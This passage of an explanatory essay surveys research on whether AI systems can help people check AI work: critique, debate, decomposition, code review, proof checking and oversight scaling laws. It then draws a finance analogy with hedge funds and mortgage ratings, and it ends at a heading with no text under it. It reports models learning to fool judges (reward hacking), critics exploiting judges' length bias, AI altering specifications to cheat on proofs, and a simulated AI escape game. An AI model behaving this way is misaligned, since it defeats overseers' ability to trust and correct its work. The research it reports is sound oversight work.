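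Supporters of automation can start with the problems that are easiest to check. Chen and colleagues consider their own kind of project comparatively safe because they use benchmarks fixed in advance to judge whether a method works. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) proposes using AI for experimental safety research, which resembles ordinary science, and having it test and improve the methods for evaluating the rest of safety research. This plan would work only if those methods improve before people have to rely on research they can't evaluate.

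A reader who commented on *Can we safely automate alignment research* doubted that safety research could keep up with work on making AI more capable. Companies doing that work can ultimately measure progress by an objective measure such as revenue, and can try again after a failure. Safety researchers depend on human judgement, which may be wrong, and they may not get a second attempt. On this view, automation could speed up work on AI's capabilities more than work on its safety.

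Bowkis and colleagues want developers to train agents to do hard-to-supervise tasks reliably before automating safety research. Developers could use AI to help break such tasks into parts that people can judge. They could also train agents on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design better ones. That training would be only as good as the existing tests, and someone would have to judge the new tests to confirm that the skill had carried over.

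They also suggest that agents could condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the condensed version, which would be scored on the accuracy of those predictions. People would have less to read and fewer hidden connections to look for. But if the original research rested on a false assumption, a condensed version that repeated the assumption could still score very well.

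Two of the paper's four authors, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, have themselves helped found Resolution, a non-profit that plans to invest heavily in automated alignment research. Its founders argue that AI far more capable than people may arrive within a few years, and that it is unclear whether alignment research will be ready. They also point out that AI agents can now run experiments and contribute to research mathematics.

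Resolution wants to combine mathematical theory with experiments to provide two different checks against false progress. Its founders expect their proofs to describe simplified versions of real systems, so even a formally correct proof would need experimental support. Theory and experiment can also miss the same problem if they share a false assumption, such as that a system will behave in use as it did in training. The founders write that they are not confident automation will work in time, even if the AI systems involved aren't scheming.

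## Can AI systems do the checking for people?

AI systems can do part of the checking, and in several experiments their criticism helped a weaker judge reject wrong answers. But AI help is least useful to people when the AI is wrong. AI checkers also tend to make the same mistakes as one another, so someone still has to test them on work whose quality is already known.

### Why evaluation might keep pace

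Optimists about delegation argue that as AI systems become able to produce work people can't judge, they also become better at helping people judge it. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that use AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone.

Only 1 in 12 people fixed the gym function that merged two back-to-back classes into one. If an AI reviewer had suggested testing two such classes, any of them could have run the test and seen the wrong result within a minute. A person with such help only has to recognise a flaw that the reviewer has pointed to, without having to find it or understand the whole program. AI reviewers don't get tired or bored, and a company can run thousands of them at once. In the Bun rewrite, they caught a memory fault that the compiler had not detected.

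On this view, each new model is better at evaluating work as well as producing it, so harder work needn't be a problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a mixed finding from 2022. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics. The optimistic view is right if criticism improves at least as fast as the work gets harder to criticise.

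### Asking an AI system to find the flaws

In the simplest method, one AI system produces the work, another lists possible flaws, and a person checks each one before deciding whether to accept the work. This assumes that flaws are easier to confirm than to find. That is true of an input that makes a program fail, but less true of a complaint that an experiment used unrealistic data, which only someone who knows the field can judge. Experiments in 2022 and 2024 showed that AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the AI systems also invented problems. Someone who can't judge a critique could ask for a critique of it, which is the idea behind *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025). That helps only if each critique is easier to judge than the one before.

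Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's solutions. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles with known answers. The stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. In some runs, a critic built on the same stronger model agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

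The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. It raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting more incorrect solutions, which lowered its false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

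In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the solutions much less often when it had the critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge and the judge treats its claims as something to verify. They acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

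### Breaking the work into parts

A person who can't judge a long piece of work may still be able to judge its parts. For example, an AI system could split the checking of a report on a company's finances into smaller questions, such as whether each figure matches the accounts and whether each conclusion follows from the figures. People and AI systems would answer these questions, and somebody would combine the answers into a verdict. This method is reliable only if every flaw lies inside a part small enough to judge and the list of parts leaves out nothing important.

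Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, took questions on which the model GPT-5-mini had low confidence and had it split each into about nine smaller ones. The model answered these, passed those it was least confident about to people, and then combined all the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on fact-lookup questions, but fell by about 42 on graduate-level science questions. There were few questions of each kind.

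The method didn't help with questions about whether an AI system was deceiving someone, because the model broke them into smaller questions about the topic of the conversation. For a conversation about gardening, it wrote questions about the gardening advice and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. All of them could be answered correctly without anyone looking for the deception.

### Debate before a judge

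In a *debate*, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. Researchers proposed this in 2018, hoping that debaters would expose each other's lies and that telling the truth would therefore be the best way to win. This assumes that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly.

Early results were mixed. Debate helped most when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, and less when the judge could see everything. So some of the benefit probably came from the debaters quoting evidence to the judge rather than helping the judge reason.

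*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent test on people. The 507 participants judged claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic airliners. Each participant chose between two statements, one true and one false. In the main debate condition, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

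Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after people read a debate. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 per cent after). But people who had read a debate still chose the wrong statement in more than four cases out of ten, compared with five if they had guessed. The adviser was also a weak comparison, because the researchers had it argue for the true and the false statement in separate runs. If it had persuaded everybody, about half would have ended up wrong. Judging by the percentages, there were roughly 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group, and with so few people the nine-point gap in final accuracy could be due to chance.

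People's confidence partly predicted whether they were right. They were at least 85 per cent confident in 28 per cent of judgements, and three-quarters of those were correct. Combining several people's choices and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy to 65 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards brought no further improvement.

With AI models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72 to 48 per cent. Carro and colleagues therefore consider debate promising for human judges but doubt that weaker models can safely do the judging.

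### Training by debate

Debate could matter more in training, where the model has thousands of chances to learn what fools the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. In ordinary training, the judge read each solution and decided whether the answer was right. In debate training, a critic argued that the solution was wrong, and the judge then voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes it received, and the critic's was the remaining share.

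In ordinary training, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to convince the judge of wrong answers. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic, 72.6 without one, and 77.3 when the researchers rewarded answers that matched the known solution. The critic raised the peak by only two points, but Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. On tasks without known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and stop the training there.

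In early trials, the critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long texts, writing longer and longer critiques and winning almost every time. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which left less room for complicated objections. They expect critics to learn to exploit the judge unless developers add a restriction of this kind. The researchers could confirm that the limit worked because the mathematics problems had known answers. Developers would have to choose a restriction for open-ended research questions without that confirmation.

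### Rewarding sound steps

Developers can also reward a model for each sound step instead of for a good outcome, much as a human reviewer can judge the work itself instead of its results. Suppose a model has to add 48, 37 and 15. It writes 48 + 37 = 75, then 75 + 15 = 100. Both steps are wrong, but the errors cancel out and the answer is right. Rewarding only sound steps avoids the problem of reinforcing these mistakes because the final answer is correct.

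*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a study in which feedback on individual steps worked clearly better than feedback on final answers in mathematics. The method assumes that somebody can judge each step and that the work is sound if every step is. Both assumptions are reasonable for a calculation, but a step in an investment plan, such as "demand will probably recover next year", is much harder to judge. Checking each step of a safety argument also doesn't reveal what the argument leaves out. If the judge is easy to persuade, training can produce steps that only seem right.

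### Does the help arrive when the AI is wrong?

An assistant is most valuable to a reviewer when the AI's own answer is wrong, because the reviewer then has to overrule it. Xu and colleagues measured this with 1,886 questions and more than 420 non-experts. GPT-5-mini got 68.9 per cent of the test questions right, and a majority vote of the non-experts got 49.9 per cent. Handing questions to people when the model's confidence was low raised the combined score to 69.3 per cent, a gain far too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

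People were right and the model wrong on 8.9 per cent of the questions, so choosing perfectly between their answers could have given about 78 per cent accuracy. But the model's confidence couldn't be used to decide which questions to hand over to people, because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong, and on questions about deception its confidence was no guide to whether it was right.

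The researchers also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions it was least confident about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent. They gained 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it had answered wrongly. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

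The smaller gain might be real, since the comparison covers only 122 questions. Experts might also do better at rejecting the model's mistakes. Still, most of the improvement came from people accepting correct answers that the model could have given without them. This raises the average without making people much better at catching errors.

### AI reviewers in real projects

Many software projects already have AI systems review code. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects, from both before and after the projects adopted AI reviewers.

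After AI agents joined the reviews, the time from proposal to decision fell in two of the three groups of projects, from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand lines in one and from 10.4 to 5.9 in the other. Part of the drop could be due to the measure, because agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes, and dividing by more lines gives a lower figure.

Review quality did not improve. Zhong and colleagues looked for six warning signs, such as a change of more than 500 lines or a review that took more than two days. At least one sign appeared in 69 to 76 per cent of reviews by people alone and in 78 to 94 per cent of those involving AI. Most of the difference came from one sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's changes. A project that uses one AI reviewer for every change will show that sign automatically, so the figures don't prove that AI reviewers are worse. They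 also don't measure how many defects reviewers missed.

How people used the AI reviews is more worrying. When an agent reviewed a change first, it usually posted a summary and a person replied with one short comment. In one case, the person had apparently not confirmed that there was a bug to fix. They wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change.

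Developers seem to find AI reviewers' advice less useful than people's. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compared suggestions in review conversations from 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted human reviewers' suggestions more often. When developers did adopt AI suggestions, the code grew more in length and complexity than it did with human suggestions. Adoption is only indirect evidence of how well AI reviewers find faults, because developers may not adopt a correct suggestion.

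### Software with a machine-checked proof

Some checks need no AI judgement. A proof assistant like those mathematicians use can also check a proof that a program is correct. Someone first writes a *specification*, which defines the valid inputs and what the output must be for each. The AI then writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification for every valid input.

*Beyond Type-checking* (2026) explains that the proof shows the program is correct only relative to the specification and its assumptions. Suppose somebody specifies that a gym member's balance is the total of all approved charges, and forgets refunds. The faulty function that ignored refunds would meet that specification, and a computer would certify it. Someone who knows how the gym handles refunds has to notice the omission.

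AI systems can also cheat on a proof by altering the specification or by finding a proof that is valid but doesn't show anything about the program's real behaviour. *AxDafny* (2026) checks for both. Even careful specifications contain mistakes. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of 43 verified software projects, used AI agents to try to prove that its hand-prepared specifications were impossible to meet or that its reference programs were wrong. This exposed errors in both the specifications and the programs. It is a good use of AI checking because a computer can confirm an agent's objection. But it wouldn't catch the missing refunds, since a program can meet that specification.

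Users usually start with a description in ordinary language, so researchers are now trying to automate writing the specification too. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) gives AI agents 581 programming problems and asks them to write a specification for each. It scores the results with hidden tests, so the scoring has the same weakness as testing. *AuXSpec* (2026) argues that writing specifications becomes a bigger obstacle as AI gets better at writing programs and proofs.

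A person can read the specification of a sorting function in a minute, but a specification of everything Bun's users rely on would be a large document that somebody would also have to check. Proofs are therefore most useful for parts of a program whose purpose can be stated briefly and clearly, such as encryption or memory handling.

### How much weaker can the checker be?

People who rely on a trusted AI system to check a more capable one need to know how large a gap in ability the trusted system can handle. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* using Elo ratings, which are used to compare the strength of chess players. If the trusted system, or overseer, has rating *G* in a particular game and its opponent has rating *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)). Equal ratings give an even chance, and an overseer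 400 points behind wins about 1 game in 11.

The researchers had many models play four games against each other. In one, a model hid a flaw in a program that still passed its tests, and another model, the overseer, had to find it. In the second, the overseer judged a debate. The other two were Mafia, a party game about finding a liar, and a simulation in which an AI system tried to escape from a company. The researchers then fitted lines relating the models' skill at each game to their general ability.

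From those lines, they estimated the overseer's chance of success against a system 400 points more capable in general. It was 10.0 per cent for the hidden flaws, 13.5 for Mafia, 9.4 for the escape and 51.7 for debate. The debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. In all four games, the estimated chance of success generally fell as the capability gap grew.

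These figures are calculated from simplified games, not measured on real work, and the researchers prompted the models to misbehave. Some results are encouraging. More capable models more often produced a hidden flaw that worked, but their working flaws were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. In the debates, more capable judges did better, and greater capability gave debaters no advantage over them.

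### When does a chain of checkers help?

A large gap in capability might be easier to cross in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly more capable one, which then helps to check the next, and so on. Every stage has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage.

Suppose the total gap is 400 points and the checker has an advantage of *A* points over an equally capable opponent, perhaps because flaws are easy to spot once someone looks. Suppose also that both sides' game ratings rise point for point with their general ability. If the gap is split into *n* equal stages, the chance that they all succeed is [1 / (1 + 10^((400/*n* − *A*)/400))]^*n*.

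| Checker's advantage at equal ability | One stage | Two stages | Four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Adding stages helps only if the checker has an advantage, and even then too many do harm. Without an advantage, each added stage is just another chance to fail. Whether a chain works therefore depends on whether checking is easier than hiding a flaw in that kind of work. Engels and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, but their calculation treats the stages as independent, and they warn that on real tasks an error at one stage could make later errors more likely.

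### Who checks the checker?

People who rely on an AI checker need a way to check it too, and another AI system is a poor choice if it makes the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company made especially similar mistakes, as did the more accurate models from different companies.

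This matters for checking because a model used as a judge accepts wrong answers it would have given itself and rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. If that continues, AI checkers will become less independent of the systems they check as people come to depend on them more. Bowkis and colleagues' worry about copies of one model sharing blind spots would then apply, to a lesser degree, to models from rival companies.

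Adding more AI judges soon stops helping much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. Under a standard formula, *n* judges with correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Ten judges are therefore equivalent to about 3.5, which is the figure the researchers give, and even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than five. The panel of nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) did not perform meaningfully better than its best member.

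A different kind of check can add more than another similar judge. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes replacing one of seven AI judges with a signal from a separate verification procedure. When the vote was split four to three, this raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Mixing different models can also help. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of different models from 58 to 64 per cent, but did not improve the accuracy of panels of copies of one model.

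The chain of checks eventually has to end in something other than a model's opinion, such as a test, a computer-checked proof, a real-world outcome, or a person who can judge the work herself. Elasky and colleagues knew which of their AI critics helped because they had the correct answers. People have no such answers when an AI critic reviews a safety assessment or a thirty-year investment plan, so anyone who relies on it has to assume that it is as good there as it was on problems people could check.

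## What happened in finance when investors judged by results?

Before 2008, investors put trillions of dollars into funds and securities whose good records or top ratings hid a small chance of very large losses. Many discovered the risk only when the losses came. They had assumed that the checks they relied on for simpler investments would also work for new ones.

### A fund that sells insurance

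A *hedge fund* is a largely unregulated investment fund, and many hedge funds don't tell investors what the fund owns. In 2007 hedge funds had to provide only regular audited statements of gains and losses, so most investors could judge a manager only by results. The usual fee was 2 per cent of the money in the fund each year plus 20 per cent of any return above a benchmark, such as the interest on government debt.

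Foster and Young (2007), in *Hedge Fund Wizards*, imagine a manager called Oz who has no investment skill. He raises $100 million for five years and aims to beat a 4 per cent benchmark by 10 points a year. He looks for an event that the market gives a one in ten chance of happening within the year, such as a large fall in share prices. He sells 110 million options, each of which pays its buyer $1 if the event happens. At 10 cents each, they bring in $11 million. Oz puts $110 million into government debt that pays 4 per cent, which covers what he would owe if the event happens, and has $1 million left for office expenses.

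If the event doesn't happen, the fund makes $15.4 million before expenses. Oz collects a $2 million management fee and a bonus of $2.28 million, which is 20 per cent of the $11.4 million above the benchmark. If it does happen, the option holders take $110 million and the investors lose almost everything.

Before fees, the fund gains an average of $4.4 million a year (0.9 × 15.4 − 0.1 × 94.6). The investors could have earned $4 million by buying government debt themselves, so Oz adds only $0.4 million. His fees take most of the fund's gain.

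The chance that the event never happens in five years is 0.9⁵, so an investor who accepts every manager with a clean five-year record would wrongly accept about 59 per cent of managers like Oz. If one manager in ten is skilled and never fails, and the rest all do what Oz does, only about 16 per cent of the managers with clean records are skilled.

### Can an unskilled manager copy any record?

Foster and Young (2007) prove in *The Hedge Fund Game* that an unskilled manager can imitate any record of steady success. Suppose a skilled manager multiplies the benchmark return by *x*₁ in the first year, *x*₂ in the second and so on, where 1.10 means 10 per cent extra. An unskilled manager can produce exactly the same record with probability at least 1 / (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*_T), where *T* is the number of years.

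The imitator doesn't need to know how the skilled manager earns his returns. Each year he sells just enough options to produce the same return if the insured event doesn't happen. If the options are fairly priced, earning an extra 10 per cent in a year carries a chance of ruin of 1 − 1/1.10, or about 9 per cent. His chance of copying ten such years is 1/1.10¹⁰, or 38.6 per cent.

The theorem also shows that if the contract never makes managers pay anything back, the unskilled manager can expect fees that are at least as large a share of his fund's expected value as the skilled manager's are. With a $100 million fund, a 5 per cent benchmark and the usual fees, he can expect to earn more than $40 million over ten years. The skilled manager earns more than $80 million, because his fund really grows faster.

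So no fee scheme without penalties can keep unskilled managers out while rewarding skilled ones, unless investors know how the manager makes his money. An investor who knew that Oz was selling insurance against a crash could work out what the insurance was worth and would probably not pay him a bonus for selling it.

The theorem shows what an unskilled manager could earn, but not how many managers behave like this. Some may sincerely believe that the market exaggerates the risk of a crash, and a few lucky years will seem to prove them right, but their investors get the same result as they would from a dishonest manager.

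### Would penalties or later bonuses stop him?

One common safeguard is a *high-water mark*, which allows a bonus only when the fund rises above its previous peak. This doesn't stop Oz, because his fund grows every year until it collapses.

Paying the bonus only at the end doesn't stop him either. In Foster and Young's ten-year example, the fund has a 38.6 per cent chance of surviving, and the manager gets a bonus of $43.3 million if it does. The paper calls this the expected bonus, but that figure leaves out the chance that the fund fails first. With that included, a manager with no skill can still expect a bonus of about $16.7 million, on top of the yearly management fees.

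Investors could require the manager to keep his own money in the fund. But his options are fairly priced, so on average his own money does about as well as the benchmark. He could also cancel his personal risk by making the opposite bet elsewhere.

Penalties are the most promising remedy in theory, but a penalty that keeps out unskilled managers also keeps out skilled ones. Suppose each manager has to deposit $10 million, which he loses if the fund fails. A skilled manager who beats the benchmark by 10 per cent a year could invest that money himself and have $25.9 million after ten years, measured relative to the benchmark, so he will run the fund only if his fees exceed $15.9 million. An unskilled manager has a 38.6 per cent chance of earning the fees and a 61.4 per cent chance of losing the deposit, so the gamble is worthwhile for him, too, if the fees exceed $15.9 million. Raising the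 deposit raises both thresholds equally.

This assumes the unskilled manager cares only about his average outcome. A manager who dreaded losing $10 million would want higher fees, so penalties probably deter more people than the theorem suggests. Foster and Young answer that such a manager could spread the risk by running several seemingly separate funds, each with a different bet. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, a later version of their paper, concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone. Delayed bonuses and clawbacks, which take back bonuses already paid, help only if investors can also see the manager's positions and strategies.

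Real contracts contain few penalties. CAIA, an association for investment analysts, summarises a study of more than 6,000 hedge funds from 1995 to 2016. The contracts set bonuses at about 20 per cent of gains, but investors effectively paid about 50 per cent, partly because one fund's losses didn't reduce the bonuses they owed to another.

### Seeing everything a fund owns

Even full disclosure may not reveal the risk. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners and calculated how it would have performed at real market prices from 1992 to 1999. The table compares the fund's results with those of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares.

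| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Months with a loss, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Total return over eight years | 2,721% | 367% |

The fund's whole strategy was to sell options that would pay out if the S&P 500 fell by more than about 7 per cent within three months or less. It lost 18.3 per cent in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt, and another 16.2 per cent in September, but finished the year up 87.3 per cent. An investor could easily have taken its survival of this one crisis as proof that it could survive others.

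Anyone who saw the fund's list of options would have understood the strategy, so Lo invented a second fund that sold no options. It bought more of a share when the price fell and sold some when the price rose, in amounts calculated to produce the same gains and losses as selling an option. Lo prints six months of the fund's weekly holdings in one share, and they look like ordinary bargain hunting. The fund held 500 such securities. An investor could read all of its accounts and still miss the risk, just as a programmer can miss a defect after reading a whole program.

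Spreading money across several funds may not help either. In another of Lo's examples, two funds normally move independently, but in any period there is a one in a thousand chance that a shock hits both. The shock's variance (a measure of how widely its size varies) is ten times that of each fund's ordinary ups and downs. The correlation between the funds' returns is less than 0.01 overall, so they look almost unrelated, but during a shock it is about 0.91, and they rise or fall almost together.

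Investors cannot realistically wait for a record long enough to measure risks this rare, as the 3/*n* rule suggests. Lo calculates that estimating a yearly risk of 5 per cent with a standard error of one percentage point would take 475 years of data.

### Did real funds take these risks?

Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned about such risks at a conference for central bankers in August 2005. In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan, 2005), he argued that the risks managers could hide most easily were *tail risks*, small chances of very large losses that a normal record of results doesn't show. Managers had a reason to take them, because investors put money into funds that did well faster than they withdrew it from funds that did badly.

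Rajan also worried that managers would copy one another. A manager who makes the same investments as everyone else can't fall far behind, and if they all fail together, he can blame the crash and find another job. The danger is greatest when managers copy one another's hidden risks. Rajan said nobody would know how serious the problem was until something tested the system, and a long calm was no reason for complacency.

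In reply, Kohn (2005), a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, defended the approach of its chairman, Alan Greenspan. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, Kohn wrote that Greenspan believed deeply in the combination of private interest and technological change.

Many real funds seem to have sold something like disaster insurance. In *Tail Risk and Hedge Fund Returns*, Jiang and Kelly (2012) studied 6,252 hedge funds between 1994 and 2009. For every percentage point that a fund lost in the 1998 crisis, it did 0.56 points worse in the crisis of 2007–2008. The funds that suffered most when the risk of a crash rose also earned about 6 per cent a year more, on average, than those that suffered least. So some of what looked like skill was probably a reward for taking the risk of a crash.

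These results are preliminary, and they don't show that managers meant to deceive anyone, since an investor may knowingly accept a higher risk for a higher return. The comparison of the two crises also leaves out any fund that closed between them. But Jurek and Stafford (2013) came to a similar view in *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments*, using a different method. They found that simply selling options on a share index, much as Capital Decimation Partners did, could closely match the risks of hedge funds as a group and their returns before fees.

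### Turning risky mortgages into safe securities

Investors in mortgage securities relied on a rating instead of a track record. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the payments. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) graded those claims, with AAA as the safest grade.

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains how a risky pool can yield safe claims. In a simple example, a bank pools two bonds, each with a 10 per cent chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise paying $1. The bank then sells two $1 claims on the pool. The junior claim takes the first loss, so it pays only if neither bond defaults, while the senior claim pays unless both do. If defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 1 per cent of the time and the junior claim 19 per cent. Under the same assumption, with three bonds and three claims,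 the safest claim fails only 0.1 per cent of the time.

The senior claim is safer than a single bond, but how much safer depends on two estimates. The first is how often each bond defaults. If each of the three bonds has a 20 per cent chance of default instead of the estimated 10, the senior claim fails 0.8 per cent of the time, eight times as often as estimated. The second is how often the bonds default together. If they always do, and each has a 10 per cent chance of default, the senior claim also fails 10 per cent of the time.

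Banks then bought the riskier slices of many pools, combined them into a new pool and sliced that too. The resulting securities were a kind of *collateralised debt obligation*, or CDO.

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5 per cent chance of default over five years. They set the correlation between defaults at 0.20 within a pool and zero between pools. The top slice of each pool, which lost money only after the pool had lost 12 per cent of its value, earned a AAA rating. The middle slice, which covered losses between 6 and 12 per cent, earned BBB−, the lowest investment grade. The researchers then combined the 40 middle slices and cut the new pool in the same way. All but the bottom 6 per cent of the new pool earned AAA, although it consisted entirely of slices rated BBB−.

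The table shows how two of these AAA ratings change when an estimate turns out to be wrong.

| Actual conditions | Top slice of an original pool | Middle slice of the second-round pool |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5% of bonds default | AAA | BBB range |
| 10% of bonds default | A range | Below the lowest grade |
| Correlation of 0.40 | A range | B range |
| Correlation of 0.60 | BBB range | C |

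If the default rate is 10 per cent instead of 5, the middle slice of the second-round pool loses half its expected payment, while the top slice of an original pool loses only about 0.01 per cent. The second-round slice depended far more on the estimates being right, even though both slices had the same rating.

Both estimates were hard to make for *subprime* mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit. Large-scale subprime lending was new, so there was little history to learn from. Many loans in a pool also came from the same areas and years, which made them more likely to fail together. By 2006, 55 per cent of CDOs by value were second-round products, backed by other sliced securities, up from 2.6 per cent in 1998.

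### Why did buyers trust the rating?

The rating agencies had graded individual companies' bonds for about a century, and they used the same scale for the new securities. Buyers assumed AAA meant the same thing on both. But an error too small to matter for a company's bond could ruin a slice of a CDO. Ratings also don't show when a loss is likely, and the top slices were designed to fail only in a severe downturn, when their owners would be losing money elsewhere too.

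Investors also had practical reasons to accept the ratings without looking further. The new securities paid more than company bonds with the same rating. Some investors had rules about which ratings they could buy, and banks had to set aside only half as much capital for AAA securities as for other investment-grade ones. Defaults were rare while the economy grew, so for years the results seemed to confirm the ratings.

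The companies that created the securities paid for the ratings, so an agency that was too strict could lose business. Moody's earned 44 per cent of its revenue from rating such products in 2006. American regulators found a message in which an analyst at one agency wrote of a deal that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". But the agencies also seem to have trusted their models. On a call with investors in March 2007, staff at Fitch, a third agency, said their model assumed that house prices would keep rising slowly. When the investors asked what would happen if prices fell by 1 or 2 per cent a year for a long period, the staff said the model would break down completely.

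### What happened to the ratings?

Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 31 per cent of the slices it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and other consumer debt, and 14 per cent of those that had started at AAA. Coval and colleagues take both percentages from the Bank for International Settlements.

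*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate report, states that Moody's and S&P began mass downgrades in July 2007 and eventually cut the "vast majority" of their AAA ratings on mortgage securities and CDOs to junk, meaning below investment grade. Elsewhere, the report says only that they had cut "many" by 2010. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put under review more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs.

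The rating agencies didn't find all their bad ratings at once. In one round of cuts, Moody's downgraded $33.4 billion of subprime securities issued in 2006 but confirmed the AAA rating of another $258.6 billion, according to National Mortgage News. Moody's expected its ratings of that year's securities to change less in future.

A downgrade is a new opinion from the same agency, so these figures don't measure how much money investors lost. Coval and colleagues' simulation suggests that losses differed greatly between securities with the same rating. Some CDOs failed outright. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes eight mortgage CDOs from one company, Maxim Group, two of which stopped paying interest, including to investors who had bought AAA slices. Agencies cut every slice of the other six to junk.

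### Did the repairs work?

After the crisis, governments and investors tried to make hidden risks visible and to change how managers were paid. The evidence that this worked is limited.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American reform law, required hedge funds to tell regulators more about their risks. *Form PF and Hedge Funds* (2016), a working paper from a government research office, found that funds with very different risks could give the same answers on the new form, especially if they held options and didn't report an estimate of their likely losses. Lo's two invented funds show why options can hide risk.

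*Stress tests* estimate how much an institution would lose in a crisis, and regulators now require them of large banks. Research on hedge funds suggests that they can help. Cassar and Gerakos found that funds that used formal risk models did significantly better in the worst months of 2008. Funds that used stress tests and similar methods also predicted more accurately how they would do in a falling market. Careful managers may be more likely to use such methods, so the methods may not explain all of the difference. A stress test also covers only the crises that somebody thinks to include, so a test of Fitch's model that left out falling house prices would not have revealed a problem.

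Delayed pay is harder to assess. Rajan proposed that top managers keep perhaps 10 per cent of their pay in the funds they run until a year after they leave. If Foster and Young are right, this wouldn't keep unskilled managers out. But Jiang and Kelly found that funds whose managers had none of their own money invested were more exposed to crashes. This may be because having money at stake makes some managers more careful, or because careful managers are more willing to invest in their own funds.

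Issuers still paid for their own ratings after the reform, which left the rating agencies' main conflict of interest in place. Banker & Tradesman, a trade paper, reported the following year that the law had done little to stop the practice. A Senate panel suggested that regulators rank the agencies by the accuracy of their ratings, which would also mean judging by results and would be slow. Fitch estimates that only about one AAA company bond in 500 defaults within ten years, so a careless agency could look as accurate as a careful one until the next crisis.

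### How far does the comparison with AI go?

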